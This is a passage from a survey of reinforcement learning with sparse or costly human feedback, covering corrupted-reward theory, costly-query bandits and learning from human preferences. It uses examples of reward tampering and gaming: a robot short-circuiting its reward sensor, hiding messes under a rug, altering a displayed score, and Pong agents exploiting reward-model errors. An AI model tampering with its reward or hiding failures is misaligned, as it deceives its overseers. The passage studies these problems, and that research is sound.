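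The true evaluation can also go wrong, and Everitt and colleagues studied this case mathematically. In their model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, which may differ in corrupt states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. If corruption can follow any pattern, no agent can do well, because it cannot distinguish a world where the shower's reward is false from one where that reward is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is false.

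Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail even when corruption is limited. In some cases where at most two of 100 risky states are corrupt, an agent that tries to infer the true rewards ends up with 1% of the reward it could have had. This happens because the agent learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can break this loop because, while the robot is in the kitchen or the laboratory, a supervisor can tell it what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it receives reports of each state's reward either from a state that is certainly safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. If at most one room distorts the reports, reports received in three rooms are enough, since at least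 two must be right and the robot can go with the majority.

The proof supports the argument about the rug only in part. It covers corruption that depends on where the robot is when it receives the evaluation, and Everitt and colleagues noted that mistaken evaluations probably need a different analysis. A supervisor who never looks under the rug will call the room clean wherever the robot is, so a majority vote repeats the error. The theorem also doesn't show that fewer labels are needed. In the model, the agent can receive an observation of some state's reward at every step, and the proof only bounds how many steps it needs. For a world with 10 states and 4 actions, in which getting from any state to any other takes at most 5 steps on average, the bound is about 21 billion steps. The bound is surely very loose, but it doesn't show that ten labels would be enough for someone who can pay for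 only ten.

An agent therefore still gains from tampering if the careful evaluation misses what the agent hid, or if the agent can alter the evaluation on its way back. A larger budget helps with the first problem if it pays for more thorough inspections, which raise d, but more inspections of the same quality don't change d.

### Learning from episodes without a reward

Amodei and colleagues listed several ways to use unlabelled episodes. The most direct is to use a reward model to predict the missing rewards, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. They thought this very feasible, because many reinforcement learning algorithms already contain something close to a reward predictor. To train the predictor more efficiently, the agent can identify salient events, such as an explosion in a shooting game, and request the reward at those moments.

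Two other methods use the unlabelled episodes to learn how the world works. Many algorithms estimate the value V of a state s from its reward r and the value of the state s′ that follows:

V(s) = r(s) + γ·V(s′)

Suppose an agent has learned from one labelled episode that the exit of a maze is worth 1 point. If it sees in unlabelled episodes that the corridor leads to the exit and the hall leads to the corridor, and γ is 0.9, it can calculate that the corridor is worth 0.9 and the hall 0.81 without another label. This assumes that the corridor and the hall carry no reward of their own. Alternatively, the agent can use the unlabelled episodes to improve a model of its environment, then use the model to plan its route. With either method, the agent can't learn that a chest in a side room is worth 10 points unless a labelled episode has included the chest.

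The paper also proposes two approaches outside this framework. One is distant supervision, in which a person supplies facts about many decisions at once, or rough hints, instead of evaluating single decisions. In language processing, for example, a developer may tell a system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. The office's users might tell the cleaning robot that one in 20 objects on the floor belongs to someone. This takes a few seconds and is enough to show that a robot that throws everything out is wrong, but a robot that saves one in 20 objects at random also fits the statistic. Amodei and colleagues also warned that such methods may assume independent examples, whereas an agent's actions affect what it meets next.

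Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the work between agents. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as which room to clean next, and passes each one to a sub-agent, which can delegate further. The top-level agent rewards its sub-agents as often as they need, so only the top-level agent needs the human's reward. In ALBA, by contrast, the person trains the weakest agent in the chain. If a building has 50 rooms and each takes 1,000 movements, the human's reward for the whole building has to guide 50 decisions instead of 50,000. Amodei and colleagues saw that the original problem can return one level down. A sub-agent may collect its reward in ways that do not serve the top-level agent's goals, such as hiding dirt under the rug when its reward depends on the room looking clean.

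### The experiments proposed and the experiments run

Amodei and colleagues proposed a series of increasingly difficult experiments. The first would use simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and show the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes. They expected the agent to learn nearly as quickly as if it saw its reward on every episode, because the reward in such tasks is simple. By Christiano's score, an agent that needed 11,000 episodes instead of 10,000 would use about a ninth as much feedback, since it would see its reward on only about 1,100 of them.

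Atari games would come next. An agent might infer how a game awards points from a few well-chosen requests, for instance by asking what it earned when an enemy ship blew up and then asking about a bigger ship. It could also learn that the score on the screen predicts its reward, and rely on that from then on. In one variant, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one, which would have directly tested the argument about hiding messes. In another, the agent would have to pause the game to see its score, so checking would take some effort. After Atari, the paper suggests tasks with more complex rewards, preferably in the real world, such as robot locomotion or industrial control. If learning were efficient enough, a person could supply the rewards.

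A year later, the agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* learned from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions, and a reward predictor supplied the rewards for the rest. Other researchers used the name semi-supervised reinforcement learning for a different problem.

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, credited Christiano and the concrete-problems paper with the idea and presented what they believed was the first practical algorithm for it with large neural networks. In their version, the reward is available in some settings but not in others. For example, a self-driving car might learn on closed courses, where instruments can measure how well it drives, and then have to drive on ordinary streets. Rewards are unlimited on the closed course, but the reward can be measured in only a limited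 range of situations, so the experiments do not count the labels an agent needs.

Their method, S3G (semi-supervised skill generalization), works in four steps:

1. An ordinary algorithm trains a first policy in the labelled settings, with every reward visible.
2. The first policy's behaviour there serves as a set of demonstrations.
3. A second policy practises in the unlabelled settings, while the method fits a reward function under which the demonstrations score well compared with the second policy's attempts.
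4. The second policy trains on the fitted reward, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

The fit assumes that the probability of an attempt τ in the demonstrations is proportional to exp(R(τ)), so attempts with a higher reward R are exponentially more common. Inferring a reward from behaviour this way is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which normally relies on human experts for its demonstrations, though S3G does not.

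Finn and colleagues compared S3G with three alternatives in simulation. One agent trained only in the labelled settings. Another used the most direct proposal from 2016, a model that predicts the missing rewards. The last saw the true reward everywhere. In the labelled settings, for example, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to jump a 20-centimetre wall, and in the unlabelled ones the wall was 50 centimetres high. The success rates cover a wide range of conditions:

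| Task | Labelled settings only | Predicted rewards | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping over a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

S3G beat the agent that ignored unlabelled experience on all three tasks in the table. On a fourth, where the arm had to find its target from an image, it raised the success rate from 69% to 92%. Simple reward prediction did worse than ignoring unlabelled experience on two of the three tasks. A predictor that has only seen low obstacles can mislead an agent facing tall ones. More surprisingly, the last column shows that complete access to the true reward led to worse results than S3G on two tasks. Finn and colleagues suggested that the fitted reward guides the agent better along the way. If so, missing labels were not the main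 problem in those tasks, and collecting more would not have helped much.

Later papers used the term "semi-supervised" for other problems. *Online Semi-Supervised Learning in Contextual Bandits with Episodic Reward* (2020) is close to the random version. Its agent makes one separate decision per round and learns the reward for that decision only in some rounds. In *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2023), the unlabelled data include every reward but not the actions.

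Four years after Christiano's post, DeepMind tested more directly how few labels an agent needs. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as putting an object in a box or stacking a toy banana. The agents learned from camera images in about 8,000 recorded episodes per task. For each task, between 16 and 47 successful episodes (0.2% to 0.6% of the episodes) had detailed labels marking when the arm had solved the task.

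A reward model trained only on those labels often led to poor policies, sometimes no better than simply imitating the successful episodes. The researchers then added the unlabelled episodes to the reward model's training, crudely treating every moment in them as a failure. The resulting policies came close to those trained on the true reward, and eight times as many labels made hardly any difference. Labels that took less effort also worked. When they marked only which episodes had succeeded, and not when, the model needed between 181 and 371 successful episodes per task to do about as well.

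In the box task, 28 episodes had detailed labels, which gives a Christiano score of about 36,000, compared with eight million for labelling everything. But Konyushkova and colleagues labelled another 89 episodes of that task to choose between reward models, which raises the score to 125,000. All four tasks had more labels for choosing between reward models than detailed labels for training.

The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. The main experiments used one that stays close to the recorded behaviour and tolerates errors in the reward model. A second algorithm, D4PG, reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one.

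These experiments were easier than the problem posed in 2016. The labels came from the simulator's own reward, so they were always correct, and success was binary. Because the agents learned from recordings and never acted during training, they also could not drift into behaviour that the labels did not cover or learn to hide their failures.

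## Charging the agent for each reward it sees, 2016–2018

In the active version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent decides which rewards to request, and researchers count the requests afterwards when they compare learners. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier, presented at a workshop in 2016 and posted online in 2020) instead puts a penalty for each request into the agent's own objective. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward subtracts c points, called the query cost. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, including rewards it chose not to see, minus its total query costs.

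The Future of Life Institute, which had also funded Christiano's work on oversight, provided the money. In a talk the following January, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans (2017) gave the goal as agents that safely learn policies aligned with human preferences.

### A bandit with a price on its results

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) uses a medical trial to illustrate the problem. The trial compares two cheap treatments, but having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but the usual mathematics of such trials leaves out the price of evaluations, so it can't be used to find that point.

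The usual mathematics is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent faces K arms and pulls one in each round. Each arm pays a random reward with a fixed average, which the agent doesn't know. Krueger and colleagues measured an agent's performance by its expected regret, the amount it loses compared with someone who knows the best arm and never pays to see a reward:

Regretₙ = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c·Qₜ) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to n

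Here n is the number of rounds, which the agent knows in advance, μ* is the average reward of the best arm, and Rₜ is the reward in round t. Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over all chance events. For example, suppose the best arm has an average reward of 0.7 and the agent spends 100 rounds on an arm with an average reward of 0.5. Its expected regret is 20 if it never looks at the rewards and 220 if it looks every time at a cost of 2 per look.

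### Why the loss grows faster

Suppose the average rewards of two arms differ by Δ. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses at most Δ per observation, by pulling the worse arm, so it loses about 1/Δ in finding the better one. When the agent has to pay for observations, each one costs c however close the arms are, so finding the better arm costs about c/Δ². The agent could also guess, and would lose up to n·Δ over n pulls if it guessed wrong.

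A large gap takes few observations to detect, and a tiny gap does little harm if the agent guesses wrong. The worst gap lies in between, where guessing wrong and finding out cost the same:

- With free observations, n·Δ = 1/Δ, so Δ = 1/n^(1/2) and the loss is about n^(1/2).
- With paid observations, n·Δ = c/Δ², so Δ = (c/n)^(1/3) and the loss is about c^(1/3)·n^(2/3).

For n = 10,000 and c = 1, n^(1/2) is 100 and n^(2/3) is about 464. These are growth rates, not predicted losses, since they leave out constant factors and an agent with an easy pair of arms may lose far less. At these rates, playing 100 times as many rounds multiplies the worst-case loss by 10 when observations are free and by about 22 when the agent is charged for them.

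Krueger and colleagues took the n^(2/3) rate from existing theory and didn't work out how the loss depends on c, the price of a label. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved that no algorithm can beat a worst-case loss of c^(1/3)·n^(2/3) by more than a constant factor. An eightfold rise in the price therefore only doubles the unavoidable loss, because the agent can buy fewer labels.

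Tucker and colleagues also calculated how many labels to buy. If an ordinary algorithm's regret after q labelled rounds is at most B·√q, where B is a constant, its average loss per round is at most B/√q. An agent that buys q labels and then stops can expect to lose at most

c·q + n·B/√q

which is smallest at q = (n·B/2c)^(2/3). With B and c both set to 1 for illustration, an agent with 10,000 rounds should buy 292 labels, or 2.9% of the total. With ten million rounds it should buy about 29,000, or 0.29%. Christiano's posts chose a small share of labelled decisions as a starting point, whereas here the small share follows from the price and the length of the job. It shrinks as the job gets longer, even though the number of labels rises.

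### Ask first, then stop for good

In a bandit, the best strategy is to accept the charge for seeing rewards for some number of rounds and then never again. Krueger and colleagues argued that an agent that declines to see a reward enters the next round with the same information and one fewer round in which to use it, so if seeing a reward wasn't worth the charge before, it can't be worth it now.

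Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved this in *The Price of Knowledge*, even for prices that differ between arms. The proof starts with any strategy and moves the rounds in which the agent pays to see its reward to the front, in the same order. The agent learns nothing from the unpaid rounds, so the paid ones have the same results on average as before. The proof then replaces the unpaid pulls with pulls of a single arm, drawn at random from those the agent would have pulled in those rounds, which leaves the expected reward unchanged.

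The proof requires each arm's average reward to stay the same. If the averages drift, an agent that has stopped asking to see rewards will not detect the change. Counterfactual oversight avoids this danger because it never stops asking for feedback. The proof also requires that the agent's choices don't lead it into new situations. The 2017 Pong agents that learned only from early labels show what can go wrong when they do.

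### Why greedy agents stop too early

An agent can in principle calculate the best moment to stop, but the number of states of knowledge it must consider grows as n^(2K) for K arms and n rounds. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 10¹⁶ states, so a practical agent needs a shortcut.

An agent can stop requesting labels too early if it uses the obvious shortcut of checking only whether the next one is worth c. Suppose arm A has succeeded in 6 of 10 observed pulls and arm B in 4 of 10. One more label can't change which arm the agent chooses, because a success would raise B only to 5 of 11 and a failure would lower A only to 6 of 11. A greedy agent therefore values the next label at zero and stops, although 50 more labels might well have shown that B is better.

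Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, had analysed the same problem for programs that decide how many simulations to run before making a move. They proved that whenever running another simulation is the greedy choice, it is also the optimal one, so a greedy program can err only by stopping too early. They also showed that an agent can't choose what to inspect by scoring each option separately and picking the highest score. In their example, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and inspecting either subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward. If a third option is certain to be worth 0, the agent should inspect A first, but if it is certain to be worth 1, the agent should inspect B first.

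Standard methods of exploration do even worse than the greedy rule. An optimistic agent assumes that untried actions are good and tries them until the results are worse than it assumed. But pulling an arm and looking at the reward always yields c less than pulling the same arm without looking, so an optimistic agent never looks. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which has a cost. The optimistic agent keeps taking the nearer coin because it never sees a reward that would correct its estimate.

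### The cost of changing one's mind

Krueger and colleagues proposed the mind-changing cost heuristic, which considers a whole run of labels at once. It estimates m, the number of further labels it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the best:

m = 2·((T + 1)·Δ)², rounded up

Here T is the number of labels the agent already has for the trailing arm and Δ is the estimated gap. The agent keeps paying as long as

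c·m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current best arm now)

where α is a setting that controls how readily the agent asks. In the example above, T is 10 and Δ is 0.2, so m is 10. Suppose 10,000 rounds remain and the agent expects to lose 0.02 points per round if it commits to A, or 200 points in all. With α = 1 and a price of 2, changing its mind would cost 20 points, so it keeps asking. At a price of 50 it would cost 500, so the agent commits to A.

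The bandit experiments used these two query costs and 10,000 rounds. They compared the heuristic with a method that estimates the value of several labels at once, one that requests a label with probability 1/t in round t, and one that stops requesting labels when the underlying algorithm settles on a single arm. The heuristic was not quite the best at either cost, but its performance varied least between them. In a test with six arms, with average rewards from 0.4 to 0.7, it did slightly better than stopping at a time fixed in advance and was much less sensitive to how its parameter was set.

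### Which states are worth asking about

In a larger environment, the agent must also choose where to query the reward. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for reaching that position can't affect any decision, and the agent has no reason to query it. The agent can see where its actions lead without a query, so it may do better to explore first and query later.

Krueger and colleagues estimated the value of information (VOI) for each action in each state by comparing two agents, one that knows the reward there and one that doesn't. VOI is the difference in their expected reward per episode. The agent then asks about that action a fixed number of times:

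number of queries = k·M·VOI / c

where M is the number of episodes left and k controls how eager the agent is to ask. As an invented case, suppose the left branch of a fork pays 0.5 and the right branch pays 0 or 0.9 with equal probability. An agent that doesn't know which will go left and earn 0.5. An informed agent earns 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.7 on average, so VOI is 0.2. With 100 episodes left, k = 1 and a price of 10, the rule prescribes two queries. At a price of 1 it prescribes 20.

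In the first case, the agent gives up 20 points for information worth 100 × 0.2 = 20 points, so it gains nothing by asking. With k = 1, the rule always has the agent give up as many points for information as the information is estimated to be worth. If the right branch gives the same reward every time, one look would be enough. Krueger and colleagues acknowledged that they had used the value of knowing a reward perfectly, not the value of seeing a few samples.

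The experiments used k = 1, query costs of 1 and 10, and 4,096 episodes in three small environments. The first was a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. The second, the "long-Y", was a corridor, also of length ten, that forks at the end, so only the last two states are worth querying. The third was a four-by-four grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal. The main alternative to the VOI rule simulated its own future under different limits on the number of queries per state and chose the best limit.

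The VOI rule did better in the long-Y because it didn't query rewards in the unavoidable corridor. The simulation method did better in the chain and the grid. In the chain, the VOI agents collected more reward, but their query costs outweighed the gain, as expected with k = 1. With a query cost of 10, an agent that never queried did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues cautioned that these results were not a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms.

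### Searching through imagined questions

Schulze and Evans tried to approximate the optimal strategy. They started from BAMCP, an algorithm that uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each action, it simulates many possible futures and builds a tree of the promising ones. Unlike optimism, this method can in principle discover that asking a question now will help later.

In practice BAMCP made almost no queries. A query lowers the agent's score immediately and helps only if the agent then uses the answer over many steps. BAMCP's simulations relied on an agent that had learned only from real queries and didn't use what it observed in the simulation, so simulated queries appeared to have no benefit. The real agent therefore didn't query, and it had nothing to learn from.

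Schulze and Evans made two changes in their version, BAMCP++. The simulated agent learns during each simulation, so it can use the answers it gets. The search also averages several simulations before deciding which branches to pursue, so one unlucky run doesn't rule out asking.

The first test used a two-armed bandit whose arms succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, with a query cost of 0.5 and at most 40 rounds. When there were more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ with 200,000 simulations came close to the score of an agent that requests three labels and then always pulls the better arm. At exactly 15 rounds, even with 100,000 simulations, it still underestimated the value of requesting a label.

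The larger tests compared BAMCP++ with two simpler agents. One used a version of the mind-changing cost heuristic. The other, First-N, asked for a reward label the first N times it tried each action in each state. The fork environments give at most 1 point of reward per episode, so a label costs at least half the reward of a perfect episode. In a late fork, only the last choice matters, while in an early fork the agent chooses at the start and every later reward is relevant.

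| Environment | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random environments | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

BAMCP++ did best on the random environments, which had five states and three actions, and on the shorter fork tasks. With 50 episodes, First-N did better. The hardest task had only ten states, but the agent had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations as before, and good plans became too rare for the search to find. First-N's crude approach also suited these tests because the rewards were all about equally noisy.

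Even the bandit result was weaker than it looked. Tucker and colleagues repeated that test in their *Supplementary Material* (2023) and found that the original mind-changing cost heuristic scored higher than BAMCP++ with far less computation. Schulze and Evans had replaced the heuristic's estimate of m with a hand-tuned constant, because m is hard to estimate outside bandits. Tucker and colleagues also found that in longer bandits the heuristic commits early, often to the wrong arm, which does little harm when labels are expensive or the arms are similar.

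### An overseer with a fixed price and instant answers

In both papers, every label has the same cost, c. This cost must be in the same units as the reward, so someone has to decide how many points in a game a minute of a person's time is worth. Neither paper proposes a way to do this. Schur and colleagues later let the cost vary, noting that a long legal argument costs more to evaluate than a short factual answer. Their agent can sometimes avoid a high-cost question by asking lower-cost ones about similar actions.

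Both papers also assume that the answer arrives immediately and concerns only what the agent is doing now. Krueger and colleagues observed that keeping a person on call itself costs money, and that nobody can give instant rewards to an agent that acts much faster than a human. Counterfactual oversight, by contrast, allows for late answers.

These models also assume that the overseer is never fooled. Labels may be noisy, but they are right on average, so if a robot hides a mess under the rug and requests an inspection, the feedback will on average reflect the mess. Parisi and colleagues made the setting more realistic by letting the agent take actions to get feedback, such as going to where an expert is. But their guarantee that the agent eventually learns to act optimally still assumes that it sees either the true reward or nothing.

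The environments were small enough for the agent to keep a separate record for every state. Atari screens rarely repeat, so an agent can't ask about each one a few times. The 2017 experiments on human preferences instead chose queries according to how much several reward predictors disagreed. Work on language models has since studied how to choose queries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) credits Krueger and colleagues with laying the groundwork, while *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a fixed budget instead of a charge for each label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined informative queries with other improvements and needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method that used 200,000.

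## Learning from human preferences, 2017: the cost measured

The query costs in *Active Reinforcement Learning* were arbitrary numbers of points. In June 2017, six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which described agents trained on the judgements of paid contractors and estimated the cost of those judgements in dollars. The researchers aimed to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude, which they considered necessary. They collected a few thousand quick choices between pairs of video clips, trained a reward model on the choices, and used its output as the agent's reward at every step.

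Other researchers had already trained agents by hand. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a trainer watches the agent live and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Knox and Stone's instructions to their Tetris trainers allowed about ten minutes for practice and 15 for the experiment. But a live trainer can't keep up with an agent that plays for hundreds of hours, and Christiano and colleagues noted that TAMER had been used on tasks that agents can learn orders of magnitude faster than the tasks in their own paper. *Deep TAMER*, published in September 2017, extended the method to high-dimensional inputs such as images. Researchers had also trained agents from comparisons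 before. In some of that work, people compared whole attempts at a task, which takes about ten times as much human time per answer as comparing short clips.

### Three processes at once

The system has three parts, which run in parallel:

1. The agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent play and sends them to a person, who answers that the left one is better, that the right one is better, that they are equally good, or that it's impossible to tell.
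3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, and the agent starts using its new predictions.

The agent carries on with the current reward model while it waits for an answer, and a choice that arrives a few minutes late is still useful. This removes one of the less realistic assumptions of the query-cost models, that the overseer answers instantly. But the agent has to learn from a reward that keeps changing, so the researchers chose learning algorithms that tolerate this. In Atari they also trained the reward model for a while before the agent began learning, in case the agent picked up a bad policy early and never recovered.

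Contractors got a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For Pong, they read that knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle is good and letting it past your own is bad. Before labelling an Atari game, they played it for five minutes, because short clips make little sense to someone who has never seen the game. They were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and ignore how the agent had got there, so having more lives left was not a reason to prefer a clip.

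So that the agent would learn only from these choices, the researchers covered the score on the screen with a black background. They also stopped telling the agent when a game had ended, since that often means the player has died. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested letting an Atari agent discover that the displayed score predicts its reward. The 2017 agents had no such proxy, so the experiments didn't test whether an agent would learn to use one properly.

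### From choices to rewards

A choice between two clips isn't a reward, so the system needs a rule that connects them. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for each step of clip 1, and R₂ the same for clip 2. The model then predicts that a person will choose clip 1 with probability

P₁ = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Suppose the agent breaks a brick in clip 1 and misses the ball in clip 2, and the reward model currently predicts totals of 2 and 1. Then P₁ is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If the totals were equal, P₁ would be 50%.

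Training makes the choices people actually made more probable. It minimises

loss = −Σ (μ₁·log P₁ + μ₂·log P₂), summed over all comparisons

where P₂ is 1 − P₁. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and after a tie both are 0.5. The system discards pairs that the person couldn't compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1, 0.81 if they call it a tie and 1.31 if they choose clip 2. In the last case, training raises the predicted rewards in clip 2 and lowers those in clip 1. Once the totals have moved to 1.4 and 1.6, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 55% and the loss has fallen to 0.60.

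The answers don't identify which moment made a clip better. The reward model has to learn this from many comparisons in which, for instance, people keep preferring clips with a broken brick, whatever else happens in them. The answers also don't set an absolute scale for reward. Total rewards of 102 and 101 lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1, so the researchers rescaled the predicted rewards to a fixed average and spread.

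People sometimes press the wrong key. When the predicted rewards of two clips differ greatly, the formula gives such a mistake almost no probability, so a single slip could have a big effect on the reward model. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 10 and the contractor picks clip 2 by accident, the loss is 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability of choosing clip 1 from P₁ to 0.9·P₁ + 0.05 and reduces the loss from the same slip to 3.

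In "Efficient feedback", Christiano had been unsure whether people should give scores or comparisons. The 2017 team found that people were much more consistent when they compared clips than when they scored them. To see how much information is lost by using comparisons, the researchers also trained reward models on the exact total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much that exact totals are hard to predict. In Atari, the two methods often gave quite different results, but neither was consistently better.

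### Which clips to show

The system trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. A pair was likely to be chosen if the models predicted 90%, 50% and 10% chances that a person would prefer clip 1. If all three predicted 50%, the system skipped the pair, since the clips might be equally good.

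Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs of clips on which their three reward models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and wrote that a query should ideally be chosen for its expected value of information, citing Krueger and colleagues. A later survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), agreed and listed choosing queries as an important research challenge. Christiano and colleagues also ran the system with randomly chosen pairs, which worked better on some tasks. They didn't explain why. One possibility is that the reward models disagree most about odd situations that hardly affect how well the agent plays. The choice of queries can't account for most of the saving in labels, which must have come from the reward model generalising from one clip to others.

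Raters need some time to understand what they are looking at, so cutting clips to less than a second or two hardly made them answer faster. With longer clips, the time per answer rose roughly in proportion to the length. A longer clip was more informative than a short one, but less informative per frame. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clips that didn't waste the rater's time, and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. They also tried single frames in the robotics tasks, but found that these would have required far more comparisons for the same result.

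### Results on tasks with a known score

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, and on seven Atari games. Each has a built-in reward that the agents never received but that the researchers could use to measure the agents' performance. The researchers could also use this reward to generate synthetic labels, with a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward.

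| Task | Comparisons | Who judged | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robotics task | 700 | Contractors (an author for two tasks) | About 35 to 60 minutes |
| Each Atari game | 5,500 | Contractors | About 5 hours |
| Backflip | 900 | Authors | Under an hour |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Authors | Under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars | 1,300 | Authors | About 1 to 2 hours |

The first and last times assume three to five seconds per answer, the average that the researchers reported for contractors.

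With 700 synthetic labels, the robots nearly matched agents that had seen the true reward at every step. Human labels were usually only slightly worse than synthetic ones, and at worst half as efficient. They were clearly better for the four-legged robot. The contractors had been instructed to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this guided the agent better than a similar bonus in the built-in reward.

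With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those with the true reward. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper and put its reviews online, found this highly unexpected, since the synthetic labels contain nothing that isn't in the true reward and so should do strictly worse. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes before a success, which gives the agent something to aim for earlier. That is plausible, and Finn and colleagues had offered a similar explanation when S3G beat agents with the true reward. But Christiano and colleagues also mentioned other possible causes, such as subtle changes in the scale of the rewards, and ran no experiment to distinguish between them.

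The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game. In Seaquest and Qbert they came close but took longer, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot without catching up. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues thought the difference could be due to contractors' mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, or an uneven pace of work that left too many labels coming from a few stretches of training.

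In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, it did better than an agent trained on the true reward. An agent scores by overtaking other cars but rarely does so by accident, so ordinary reinforcement learning has little reward to learn from. The contractors preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to overtaking, which rewarded it for partial progress. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) summarised the failures more bluntly than the paper did in *Learning through human feedback*, on DeepMind's website, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz and colleagues, 2018) later added recorded human play to the comparisons.

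### A backflip in under an hour

The method was meant for tasks that have no score. In one, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. This took 900 comparisons, or 900 bits of information if each answer is just left or right, about as much as a 112-character text message. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the person spent less than an hour giving feedback, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

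For comparison, the researchers wrote a reward for the backflip by hand. It combined the robot's rotation speed, height and a few other measurements. Writing it took two hours, and the resulting flip was less elegant. Christiano had suggested earlier that oversight could cost less than paying engineers to write correct rules. Here it did, although this was one task and the researchers judged elegance by eye.

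"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes teaching a two-legged robot to run on one leg and an Enduro driver to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The driver managed this for a substantial part of each episode but got confused when the background changed. Leike, Martic and Legg wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, even for new behaviours such as backflips. In the paper, however, all the comparisons for the new behaviours came from the authors, who knew exactly what they wanted and how the algorithm worked. The contractors had shown that non-experts could teach tasks with simple written criteria, but nobody had yet tested whether they could teach a backflip as quickly.

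### Why asking early wasn't enough

In the bandit models of the previous year, the best plan was to request all the labels first and then never ask again. Christiano and colleagues tried something similar, collecting all the labels at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and agents that pursued this part behaved strangely. In Pong, agents that had learned only to avoid losing points kept up extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of shots.

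An untrained Pong player's clips, like those of the Breakout beginner, show many missed balls and hardly any points won. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no label covers, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike, Martic and Legg pointed out that some of the resulting estimates will be too high, and that the agent will then seek out those situations. An agent can keep a volley going just by returning the ball, so if its reward model overrates volleys, it has no incentive to try for a point.

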